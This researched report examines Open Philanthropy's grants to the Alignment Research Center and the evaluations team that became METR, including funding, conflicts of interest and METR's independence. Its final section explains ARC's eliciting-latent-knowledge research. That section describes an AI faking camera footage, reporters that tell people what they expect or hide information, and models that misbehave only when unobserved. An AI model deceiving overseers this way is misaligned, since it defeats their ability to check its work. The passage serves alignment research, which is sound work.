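# Open Philanthropy's grants to the Alignment Research Center and the team that became METR

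## The organisations and the published grants

Open Philanthropy was an American grantmaking organisation whose causes ranged from malaria prevention to the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. It was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its staff investigated possible grants and recommended some of them. The money usually came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. This arrangement has continued under the new name. When Coefficient Giving (2026) announced its largest grant ever, for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Good Ventures was funding its $212 million share.

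In 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended two grants, $1,515,000 in all, to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, founded ARC in April 2021 to work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human interests. ARC's theorists worked on mathematical questions that grew out of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI model to report what it has learned when people cannot check the answer. A separate team, ARC Evals, tested existing models for dangerous abilities.

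Beth Barnes joined ARC from OpenAI in 2022 to start the ARC Evals team. Its early tests were about "autonomous replication", which the team defined on its old home page as an AI's ability to survive on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. The team also described itself there as "largely siloed from ARC's other work". In December 2023 it became an independent nonprofit, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR).

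The main dates are these:

- April 2021: Christiano founds ARC.
- March 2022: Open Philanthropy recommends $265,000 for ARC.
- During 2022: Barnes starts ARC Evals, and ARC hires six people for it by the end of the year.
- November 2022: Open Philanthropy recommends a further $1,250,000 over two years. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose foundation had also given to ARC, goes bankrupt the same month.
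- Mid-2023: the first large grants meant only for ARC Evals appear.
- December 2023: ARC Evals becomes METR. The legal and financial separation follows in 2024.

When Open Philanthropy backed ARC in March 2022, the organisation was mostly a handful of theorists, but its evaluations work soon outgrew its theoretical research. ARC reported 8 employees and spending of $1,425,170 in its tax return for 2022, which Intellispect's *Alignment Research Center* page reproduces. For 2023 it reported 28 employees and spending of $6,272,135, according to the copy of the return at Siviq, a site that republishes nonprofits' tax data. Of the 2023 total, $4,163,939 went on evaluations, $938,180 on theoretical research, and the rest on management and fundraising.

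### The two grant pages

Open Philanthropy published a three-sentence page for each of the two grants. It described the March 2022 grant of $265,000 as general support, which means ARC could spend the money on any of its work. It wrote that ARC develops alignment strategies that industry can adopt today and that will scale to future machine learning systems, and it placed the grant in its focus area of potential risks from advanced AI.

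On the second page, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,250,000 over two years, again for general support, and noted that this followed the March support. It described ARC as working to align AI with human interests and preferring methods that would work in today's machine learning and also "effectively scale up to future systems". Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center* entry repeats the text and dates the award to November 2022.

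These stated reasons only describe what ARC was trying to do. They don't explain why Open Philanthropy thought ARC would succeed, or why it gave $1,250,000 rather than half or double that. The description is also largely ARC's own. In its 2022 tax return, ARC described its current work as testing what the most advanced models can do and "developing an alignment strategy that could be adopted in the industry today". Open Philanthropy's pages closely paraphrase the part about alignment and omit the part about testing capabilities.

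By the end of 2022 ARC had six new people working on evaluations, out of a staff of eight, yet Open Philanthropy's grant description from November did not mention them. Whoever handled the grant may have been thinking only of ARC's theory work, or someone may have just reworked the description from March. The text fits both explanations, and it does not prove that Open Philanthropy didn't know or care about the evaluations team.

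Open Philanthropy also published no forecast of what ARC would produce and no criteria for success or failure, so readers cannot judge the grants against what it expected at the time. It did not name the investigator, the staff member who looked into the grant and argued for it. This omission is more important than usual because Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, was also an officer of ARC. Neither page has a later note on how the grants turned out.

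Granted's *Alignment Research Center* page, which draws on foundations' tax filings, lists $265,000 from Good Ventures in 2022 for "general support" but describes the larger payment, which it dates to 2023, as "research related to AI alignment". That phrase was probably not a binding restriction, since Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures both published the grant as general support. Even if it was, it might not have kept money away from evaluations, because many people would count testing models for dangerous abilities as alignment-related research.

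### The FTX money

Earlier in 2022 the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of FTX, had given ARC another $1.25 million. After the exchange collapsed, ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* that the money belonged "morally (if not legally)" to FTX's customers or creditors, and that it would set the money aside and return it once the bankruptcy made clear how to do so responsibly. ARC called the decision easy because it hadn't spent most of the grant and had "other supporters happy to fill our funding gap". In a 2024 update, ARC reported returning the grant, less legal and administrative expenses, to the bankruptcy estate.

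Open Philanthropy's $1.25 million grant may have replaced the $1.25 million that ARC gave up, but this is an inference from the matching amounts and the grant's date, which is the month FTX failed. ARC said that someone would replace the money but did not name its other supporters, and neither Open Philanthropy nor Good Ventures mentioned FTX in connection with the grant.

If Open Philanthropy's November 2022 grant was meant to replace ARC's FTX money, the two organisations would have had to arrange it quickly, because FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, less than three weeks before the end of the month. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the alignment nonprofit Resolution, formerly Sequent, praised the same funder for its speed in 2026, when the process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. A top-up for ARC, which Open Philanthropy had already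 funded in March, could have been quicker. It is also possible that a two-year renewal was already planned and that $1.25 million, a fairly round number, came up twice by chance.

Whether the grant replaced lost money or added to existing funds matters for its counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Replacement money sustains existing plans, while additional money pays for something extra. ARC was not about to close in either case. At the end of 2022 it had net assets of $3,363,150, after subtracting an unlabelled liability of exactly $1,250,000 that was gone a year later and was presumably the FTX money. Open Philanthropy's larger grant doesn't seem to be included in those net assets, since Good Ventures' payment appears under 2023 and ARC recorded no grants receivable at the end of 2022.

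At ARC's 2022 rate of spending, $3.36 million would have lasted well over two years, but at its 2023 rate it would have lasted a bit more than six months. The extra $1.25 million looks like more than ARC needed at its 2022 size, but like real help given that it was about to hire twenty more people.

### Who paid for the evaluations team

The large grants that named the evaluations team came from funders other than Open Philanthropy. The largest was a recommended $3,247,000 for "General Support of Evals Team", listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023). In the fund's process, a panel of recommenders (six in that round) estimate the value of giving each applicant more money, and an algorithm turns their estimates into suggested grants, which the funders can adjust. The funders were Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the Future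 of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The sum for ARC Evals was the largest on the list, and more than twice the total that Open Philanthropy recommended in its two grants to ARC as a whole.

Two other entries are probably parts of the same recommendation rather than further grants. The Future of Life Institute's *Alignment Research Center* (2023) page lists $1,401,000 for ARC Evals, and Cause IQ's *Alignment Research Center* page, which collects grants from funders' tax filings, lists $1,846,000 from the charity Founders Pledge for the same team. The two amounts add up to exactly $3,247,000, the amount of the recommendation, so Founders Pledge was probably the channel for Tallinn's part. Counting all three entries would double the team's income from this source.

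In August 2023, the Longtermism Fund, which pools donations from many people, gave the team a smaller grant of $220,000. In Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund August 2023 Grants Report* (2023), Longview Philanthropy, which picks the fund's grants, cited the team's strong plan for contributing to AI governance and its "promising early progress". Open Philanthropy published less explanation than this for a sum nearly seven times as large. Giving What We Can added that the team still needed millions of dollars for its plans over the next 18 months.

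These earmarked grants come to $3,467,000, or about 83% of the $4,163,939 that ARC spent on evaluations in 2023. Even if ARC received and spent all of it that year, other money must have covered the remaining $697,000 or so. ARC had general funding it could use for this, from Open Philanthropy and others. Cause IQ also lists $1,500,000 in general support from Effective Ventures Foundation USA, an umbrella charity, but doesn't show where that money originally came from. ARC may also have received more earmarked grants. It took in $10,043,543 in contributions in 2023, and the public copy of its return withholds the donors' names.

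ARC started the evaluations project and hired its staff in 2022, before any of the earmarked grants above. At the end of that year, only $17,457 of ARC's $3.36 million in net assets had donor restrictions, so ARC very likely paid for the team's early work with general-purpose money. Open Philanthropy's $265,000 was part of that money and made up about 6% of ARC's contributions for 2022.

After the separation, METR found much larger backers. The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference nonprofit TED, raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project of METR and the research institute RAND. About $17 million of this was for METR, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR's list of the people and foundations behind the initiative includes the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation, and ends with "and more". Neither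 this list nor the funding note on RAND's *Canary* page names Open Philanthropy.

METR's current list of supporters also does not include Open Philanthropy under either of its names. METR thanks the Audacious Project for its "first institutional-scale funding", and also lists individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, several foundations, the UK's AI Security Institute and recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The list ends with "many others", so an absence from it is decent evidence, but not proof, that a funder has not supported METR. The list also includes pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and by the German donation platform Effektiv Spenden. METR does not say whose money is in those pools, so they could have included Open Philanthropy money, though there is no sign that they did.

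One visible route from Open Philanthropy to METR runs through ARC. In its 2024 tax return, which Siviq also reproduces, ARC reported paying METR $4,477,169 as a "Program Spin-off". Kindora's *Alignment Research Center* page lists the same transfer as $4,553,935, dated 2025. The $76,766 difference is within a couple of hundred dollars of the book value ARC's equipment would have had after depreciation in 2024, so perhaps one figure includes laptops and furniture and the other doesn't, but that is a guess.

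The transfer from ARC almost certainly made up about a third of METR's 2024 contributions. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* page lists contributions of $13,603,035 for that year. METR's net assets at the end of the year exactly equalled its surplus for the year, which means it started the year with no net assets and the ARC money was almost certainly counted in those contributions. Up to $1,250,000 of the transfer, or 28%, may have come from Open Philanthropy's general support, but it could only be that much if ARC spent nothing from the November 2022 grant for more than a year.

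### How much of the $1,515,000 went to evaluations

ARC was free to use these grants for either kind of work, and money in a general account isn't labelled by purpose, so the share that went to each could be anywhere from none to all. Any estimate depends on the rule used to divide the money.

The simplest rule is to split the grants the way ARC split its spending. In 2023, ARC spent 81.6% of its programme spending on evaluations ($4,163,939 out of $5,102,119). If the same share applies to both grants, about $1,236,000 went to evaluations.

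But this ignores the earmarked grants, which ARC could not spend on theory. If ARC spent those first and used general money only for the rest, general money paid for $697,000 of evaluations and all $938,000 of theory. Evaluations then took about 43% of the general money, and the share of Open Philanthropy's grants that went to them falls to roughly $646,000. That figure also depends on when ARC spent the earmarked money. At the end of 2023, ARC still had $1,146,000 in assets with donor restrictions. If that was all unspent money for the evaluations team, ARC must have covered more of the team's costs from general funds during the year, and the estimate rises back to about $1.0 million.

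All of these figures apply one year's pattern to grants that ARC could spend from 2022 to 2024, which is awkward given the two-year term. ARC Evals became METR about 13 months into the 24. If ARC spent the larger grant evenly, it spent about $677,000 before the split and $573,000 after. With the $265,000 from March 2022, at most about $942,000 could have paid for evaluations while the team was still ARC Evals. Any grant money beyond that would have had to reach the team through the spin-off payment. The even pace is also an assumption. Good Ventures seems to have made its payment in full in 2023, and ARC could have spent it within a few months or held on to it.

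None of these numbers is very reliable by itself. It is reasonable to think that Open Philanthropy's money helped the evaluations team, particularly at the start, but not that the grants were responsible for everything that became METR. From 2021 to 2023, ARC received $14,985,193 in contributions, and Open Philanthropy's two grants were about 10% of that.

The ARC grants were also small by the funder's later standards. Its 2026 grant to Resolution, a single nonprofit, is $160 million, roughly 106 times ARC's two grants combined, for broadly the same purpose of rigorous alignment research. Of that, $108 million is a base amount, and the other $52 million depends on Resolution's success in hiring and its need for computing power. Open Philanthropy published no such conditions for ARC.

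## Personal and financial ties between the funder and the grantees

When Open Philanthropy recommended its grants to ARC in 2022, its co-chief executive was an officer of ARC and one of its own senior researchers was engaged to ARC's founder. Both are conflicts of interest, meaning personal or financial ties that could sway a judgement, or that a reasonable outsider could think would sway it. Having one isn't misconduct. Very few people worked on AI alignment in 2022, and a funder that refused to deal with friends and former colleagues would have struggled to find anyone to fund. The ties are better judged by how Open Philanthropy handled them, and it published very little about that.

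### Open Philanthropy's rules

Open Philanthropy posted a 2025 summary of its internal conflict-of-interest policy on its website. The rules may have been slightly different in 2022, since the organisation updates them from time to time. Open Philanthropy acknowledges that many of its staff have close ties to organisations that benefit from its grants. It considers these ties risky but also useful, because they give staff information they would otherwise lack.

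The strictest rules are for grant investigators, and they work like this:

1. The investigator lists every relationship or financial interest that might overlap with their grants. This includes family, romantic partners, close friends, anyone who supports them financially, former employers, and professional mentors and mentees.
2. The investigator updates the list at least once a year, and preferably whenever something changes.
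3. The legal team reviews the list, consults the organisation's leadership, and picks out the "material conflicts" that call for action.
4. The legal team then chooses a remedy. The mildest is to tell the other people who approve the grant. A stronger one is to have an independent reviewer evaluate it, and the strongest is recusal, where the investigator stays out of the investigation altogether. The choice depends on how intense the conflict is, whether someone else could reasonably do the review, and how likely bias (or the appearance of it) is.
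5. At the start of each investigation or renewal, the investigator makes sure that their manager and the other approvers know about the conflict and the remedy.

Staff who don't investigate grants report conflicts of interest to the legal team, which decides how to handle them. Open Philanthropy may treat failure to disclose a conflict as a performance issue.

One of the policy's examples of a conflict is a staff member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee, which is very close to the situation with ARC. But none of the steps involves telling the public. The third step is also awkward if the person with the conflict is one of the leaders the legal team consults. Open Philanthropy had two chief executives in 2022, so the other could have stepped in, but the summary has no special rule for this.

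### Christiano, Cotra and Karnofsky

Paul Christiano's connection to the funder predates ARC. In March 2017, when he was a researcher at OpenAI, Open Philanthropy (2017) disclosed that he was one of its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Holden Karnofsky, then its executive director. Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, was also an adviser and lived there too. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

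Ajeya Cotra was a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy. She co-wrote ARC's December 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge with Christiano and others. She was engaged to Christiano by early 2022 and is now married to him. The first grant, in March 2022, therefore supported both her future husband's organisation and a line of research she had helped to start. There is no public evidence that she investigated or approved either grant.

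In 2024 Cotra led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in technical AI safety, and she later joined METR's technical staff. Open Philanthropy published no new grant to ARC after 2022, so none dates from her time in charge. She could have recused herself, or ARC could have never asked for more money. The tie may also have hurt ARC, since a funder that worries about appearances might pass over a good applicant because the grant would be awkward to explain.

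Karnofsky's conflict was more direct, because he held positions at both the funder and the grantee. In March 2023, a few months into the larger grant's two-year term, he took leave from Open Philanthropy to work on AI safety standards alongside ARC. He later advised METR without pay. While a leader of Open Philanthropy, he was married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, one of the companies whose models ARC Evals was set up to test. He joined Anthropic in 2025, after the two years of the November 2022 grant were over, so the job can't have had much to do with how ARC spent the money.

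### What Open Philanthropy disclosed

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky got a seat on OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. A section of the grant page headed "Relationship disclosures" covers the shared house, the advisory roles and the engagement in two sentences. The disclosure is unusually candid, but the page doesn't explain how Open Philanthropy dealt with these ties or mention any recusal or independent review.

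Open Philanthropy named no ties, recusals or investigator on its ARC pages from March and November 2022. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* has no disclosure either. The omission looks bad next to the OpenAI page, because Open Philanthropy's ties to ARC in 2022 were closer than its ties to OpenAI in 2017.

But the OpenAI page was an exception. Open Philanthropy said there that it was writing about the grant largely because of its size and unusual structure, and the two ARC grants together were only about 5% as large. Open Philanthropy's practice also changed over time. Vipul Naik, who has followed the funder's work for years, lists his own Facebook post of 30 August 2017 about a change to its policy on relationship disclosures. That October, Open Philanthropy still named the investigator, Nick Beckstead, on its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute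 — General Support (2017)* page. By December 2022 it was publishing pages in the same bare form as the ARC pages, such as *FAR AI — General Support (2022)*, for a grant to another AI safety nonprofit.

Open Philanthropy probably treated ARC like its other grantees, and there's no sign that it hid these ties in particular. Its usual practice isn't very reassuring, though, because if a funder leaves every conflict of interest off its grant pages, readers can't tell which grants had one.

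Open Philanthropy may have followed every step of its internal process even for a tie that a public page omits. Cotra and Karnofsky may have disclosed their ties and stayed out of both decisions, or disclosed them and taken part with the other approvers informed. The public record is consistent with either account. It seems unlikely that nobody at Open Philanthropy knew of the ties, since the organisation had itself published Karnofsky's connection to Christiano in 2017.

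A fuller disclosure would have revealed the ties, but not whether they changed the decision. Other funders' choices are better evidence of that. The FTX Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund both backed ARC on a similar or larger scale, which suggests that a funder could find ARC worth supporting without someone there being engaged to its founder. The comparison is imperfect because most people in such a small field know each other, and the other funders may also have had ties to ARC.

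### The dispute over METR's independence

These old connections became a public issue in September 2026, when Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. He named METR as an example and compared the role to that of supervisors who work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argued that it was not, because METR was too small, had no power that Anthropic couldn't take away, and was not independent. In November, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) criticised METR and the other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. He argued that the same billionaires invest in AI companies and fund the charities behind the evaluators, and that staff move freely between the companies, charities and evaluators.

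METR's independence matters a lot because outsiders can't check much of its evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR could freely state its main conclusions and tell readers about the redactions, but readers still have to trust its judgement of the evidence they can't see.

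#### The funder's stake in Anthropic

Gyges's financial argument starts with Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it funded ARC, and METR came out of ARC. All of this is true, but the amount is small, since Open Philanthropy's part of ARC's spin-off payment was at most about 9% of METR's contributions for 2024. Gyges accepts that METR seems to have mostly cut this tie.

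Gyges also alleges that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving paid for. If this is right, the sum would be eight times the most that METR could have received through ARC, so it would matter much more than the 2022 grants. METR's list of supporters includes neither RAND nor Coefficient Giving, but the list is incomplete, so their absence doesn't refute the claim. Gyges suspects there was a tacit understanding that RAND would pass the money on to METR, but admits to having no proof.

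METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by their employees or at their direction, a rule it repeats in *Why donate?*. The rule would exclude a gift from Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, but not one from a foundation whose donors own shares in Anthropic, which is the kind of money Gyges is worried about.

METR's rule on donations from AI company employees used to be looser. In an earlier fundraising post, METR said it was open to these donations as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. It cited this as an example of how it was "not immune from conflicting incentives". The current rule is much stricter than the one at Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its revenue in 2025 came from Anthropic employees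 and 6% from OpenAI employees.

#### Shared donors

Bak-Coleman's claim about shared donors is well supported, although Open Philanthropy isn't the best example of it. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also invested in it. Tallinn's share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendation for ARC Evals was probably larger than Open Philanthropy's two grants to ARC combined. METR lists Schmidt's foundation, Schmidt Sciences, as a supporter.

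Some of these investors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles so that they no longer profit personally. Bak-Coleman anticipates this defense and argues that the structure is the problem, whatever the donors' intentions. He asks how people would feel if oil companies and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" backed the oil industry's evaluators. This is a fair point about appearances, but it leaves out that many of these donors fund AI safety because they think AI could be catastrophic, which gives them reasons to want a harsh report as well as a kind one.

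An investor in Anthropic would also have an interest in what METR publishes about OpenAI. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman 2026) points out that the forum's standard mostly does not address this conflict. The standard bars a company from controlling the evaluator that assesses it, but it does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so, and only requires the evaluator to disclose a competitor's ownership stake. This criticism applies only to the standard, since no donor is known to control METR.

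#### Free access to models

METR takes no cash from AI companies, but it accepts free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. Gyges argues that METR's supply is worth millions of dollars. METR discloses that it uses "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering, but does not give their value. It would be strange to make an evaluator pay the company whose model it is testing. The free tokens for research and engineering are harder to defend, because they save METR money it would otherwise have to raise.

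The companies' control over future access is probably a bigger problem than the price. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. METR as an organisation holds no such equity, but any evaluator that needs a company's permission to see its unreleased models depends on that company to some extent, even if the evaluator has no connection to Open Philanthropy.

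#### Staff and friends

Gyges notes that several prominent METR employees used to hold prominent roles at Coefficient Giving. Cotra is one of them. This shows that the two organisations draw on the same people, but it is weak evidence about the 2022 grants, because METR did not exist then and nobody could have been seeking a job there.

Moves between METR and the companies it assesses are more serious. Bak-Coleman gives two examples:

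- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which covered OpenAI. METR did not list his recent job in the report's conflict checklist.
- One evaluator on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR correctly answered "No" to the checklist's question about working for both at once, since the question doesn't cover job talks.

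METR disclosed the job talks in its own report, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them, so the weak point is the checklist. Scientific journals usually ask about recent interests as well as current ones. PNAS, for instance, counts any competing interest from the previous 48 months.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports a different defence from AI companies and safety officials, who said that the research community has always been small and that people from the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models. That explains why the ties are so common, but it doesn't make them harmless. Some White House officials and AI executives told Curi that existing groups are too close to the top companies.

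Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. But the shared house on record is the one where Karnofsky, Amodei and Christiano lived in 2017. This shows how close the funder and ARC's founder were to Anthropic's future chief executive, but it is much weaker evidence about the people who now do METR's assessments.

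### Christiano's seat at OpenAI

Bak-Coleman quotes a test from METR's conflict policy. Staff should write down the full details of any potential conflict and what the people concerned contributed, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose in its reports any that remain.

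On 9 September 2026, Christiano announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee. Dmytro Syzov reported for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) that this committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model. Cotra works at METR, which assesses OpenAI.

Cotra had already worked on OpenAI by then. She co-led the *Frontier Risk Report*, which Rob Wiblin covered in a video that May. Curi also reported that Christiano's wife was one of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

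The spokesperson's reply is a decent answer for the May report, unless the board seat was already under discussion. For the Hugging Face investigation, the dates are much closer. People usually discuss a board seat for some time before they take it, and if those talks overlapped with the investigation, the conflict began before the announcement. The spokesperson addressed when Christiano joined but not when the talks started. Bak-Coleman found the same gap in the forum's checklist, which doesn't count a pending job offer.

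Any work by Cotra on OpenAI after 9 September would very likely fail METR's test. Her husband, Christiano, now helps decide whether OpenAI's models are safe enough to release, and a bad report from METR could imply that his committee had made a mistake. But a critical report could also help him argue for stricter safeguards, since he has written that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A reasonable reader would trust her work less and would not know which way to correct for possible bias.

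METR has continued to assess OpenAI. On 22 October, according to METR's *Updates* page, it published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. One METR employee did the work with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. If Cotra had no part in it, there is little reason for concern under METR's conflict-of-interest standard, which covers only the staff who worked on an assessment. An outsider might still wonder how freely a small team can criticise a committee that includes a colleague's husband.

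METR's promise covers only the conflicts that remain after it has tried to reduce them. If it keeps Cotra away from OpenAI work, it may consider the matter settled and leave it out of the report. As with the ARC grant pages, readers then couldn't tell whether a conflict had been handled well or not at all. METR could fix this by stating in each report on OpenAI whether Cotra had any role in it.

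## What ARC's theoretical research has produced

When Open Philanthropy recommended its first grant in March 2022, ARC's theorists were mainly working on eliciting latent knowledge. Three months earlier, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) had used a story about an AI guarding a diamond to explain the problem.

### The diamond and the cameras

To protect a diamond, the AI runs a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Most of the sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might stop a thief, while another might produce the same footage by letting the thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera.

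The predictor must represent the trick internally, or it couldn't predict the footage so accurately. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered adding a "reporter", which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope that its answers stay true in cases they can't check.

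Two very different reporters would do equally well in training. A "direct translator" translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that. In the easy cases the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers and training does not clearly favor the honest one. They disagree when a thief has fooled the camera, because the simulator reports that the diamond is still there while the translator reports that it is gone. Mistakes by the human labellers make the problem worse, because the simulator reproduces them and so matches the training labels better than the translator does.

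ARC approached this as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who looks for a plausible case where it fails. One such case is enough to rule out the method. Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022 towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard.

### The prize contest

In January and February 2022, ARC offered prizes for new proposals. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. The total of $274,000 was slightly more than Open Philanthropy's first grant.

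A proposal didn't have to solve ELK to win. It only had to get past the counterexamples that ARC had already listed. ARC grouped most of the entries by the counterexamples that defeated them:

- Some entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers differ between worlds that look the same on camera. A dishonest reporter can pass by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers and varying its answers arbitrarily. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best of these proposals received only honourable mentions.
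- Others wanted to reward a reporter whose answers help a second AI with some task. The reporter can hide useful information in its phrasing, or in its answers to questions that people can't settle.
- Another idea was to penalise answers that change a lot when the predictor's state changes only a little. But the predictor might store facts as something like sentences, where inserting "not" is a tiny change in the state and a huge change in the world.

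ARC was pleased with the quality of the entries but wrote that most explored approaches it had also considered. It credits Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, in two of the prizewinning families of proposals. He was working on the technical problem himself just before the first grant, so he understood what ARC was trying to do, whatever his conflict of interest.

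### From honest answers to explanations

ARC then moved from asking a model questions to explaining its behaviour. In November 2022, Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu published *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, which ARC described as central to its approach to ELK. They wanted a general theory of heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by assuming its parts are unrelated until someone points out a connection. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can turn out to be wrong, and a better one can then replace it.

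Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. If they are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that chance by running the model on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million. If two of the conditions have a common cause, the estimate has to go up.

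Explanations of this kind might help with the diamond problem through "mechanistic anomaly detection". In training, the predictor expects to see a diamond on camera because the diamond is there. If a new plan leads to the same prediction for some other reason, people should be suspicious, even if they can't say what the reason is. This would remove the need to train an honest reporter. But in ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), the researcher Michael Winer writes that he can't begin to explain how the method would work, and doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either. ARC has mostly set it aside for now.

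Estimating the probability of rare outputs was more tractable. A model could pass every test and still do something terrible once in a billion runs, perhaps only when its input suggests that nobody is watching. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* tested ways to estimate how often a transformer, the kind of network behind most chatbots, would produce a given rare token. Methods based on the model's internals beat plain random sampling. Importance sampling, which picks inputs likely to trigger the event and then corrects the estimate for that bias, worked better still.

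This leaves part of the original problem unsolved, since someone still has to define a catastrophe in a way that the AI can't get around by faking the evidence. If doctored footage can fool a detector into registering the diamond as safe, even a perfect estimate of how often the detector goes off won't show how often the diamond is actually unsafe.

### The matching sampling principle

By 2025, ARC had settled on judging its explanations by whether they predict a network's average output at least as well as running the network on random inputs does. ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it uses the network's structure and does not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones.

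The simplest case is a single neuron that computes max(0, z), where z comes from a standard normal distribution. Its average output can be calculated without any samples, as the integral of z·e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) from zero to infinity, which is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging 100 random samples instead gives an estimate with a standard error of about 0.058, and reducing that to 0.001 would take around 341,000 samples.

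Estimation gets harder with a second layer. Suppose the next neuron computes max(0, a − b), where a and b are both max(0, z) for the same z. Its output is always 0 because a and b are equal. An estimator that treats a and b as independent and their difference as normally distributed would put the average output at about 0.33. Tracking the covariance between a and b fixes this error, but covariances only describe pairs. Relationships among three or more neurons require higher-order statistics called cumulants, and a layer of 256 neurons has about 17 million third-order and 4.3 billion fourth-order cumulants, counting duplicates.

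In a wide network with random weights, each neuron adds up many nearly unrelated contributions, so its input is close to normal, and the higher cumulants are small and can mostly be ignored. But training selects weights because they work well together, so the network may depend on a particular high-order relationship, and an estimator that drops it will get the wrong answer.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) states the principle for a network M with parameters θ, which takes a context c and an input x and returns a number. For every architecture there is an estimator G, and for every θ there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

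1. G runs in time O(Time(M)/ε²), which is the time needed to run the network on 1/ε² samples, up to a constant factor.
2. Its average squared error over random contexts is no worse than the error from that many samples: E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))].
3. G is mechanistic.

Because the context is random, the explanation π can't simply contain the answer. If there were only one fixed question, π could be a single number that G outputs.

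ARC also has a "train and explain" version, in which an algorithm must find π in roughly the time it takes to train the network. This is the version with practical value, because an explanation can't make AI safer if nobody can find it. ARC considers doubling the cost of training well worth it to avoid a catastrophe, but AI companies may disagree.

The third condition has no formal definition. ARC gives the example of an estimator that starts with an estimated average output of 0, checks 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, and gets 1 each time. A sampling estimator would return 1, but a mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ, because the checks give no structural reason to expect the same output from the other inputs. The mechanistic answer makes more sense for a model that might behave well only on the inputs people check, even though it looks unreasonable at first.

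Nobody can strictly prove or refute a principle that contains an undefined term, although researchers can test particular cases. In *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, a reader outside ARC values the work as an attempt to set a clear goal for research on the insides of neural networks, where earlier goals were often just catchy phrases.

### Results for random networks

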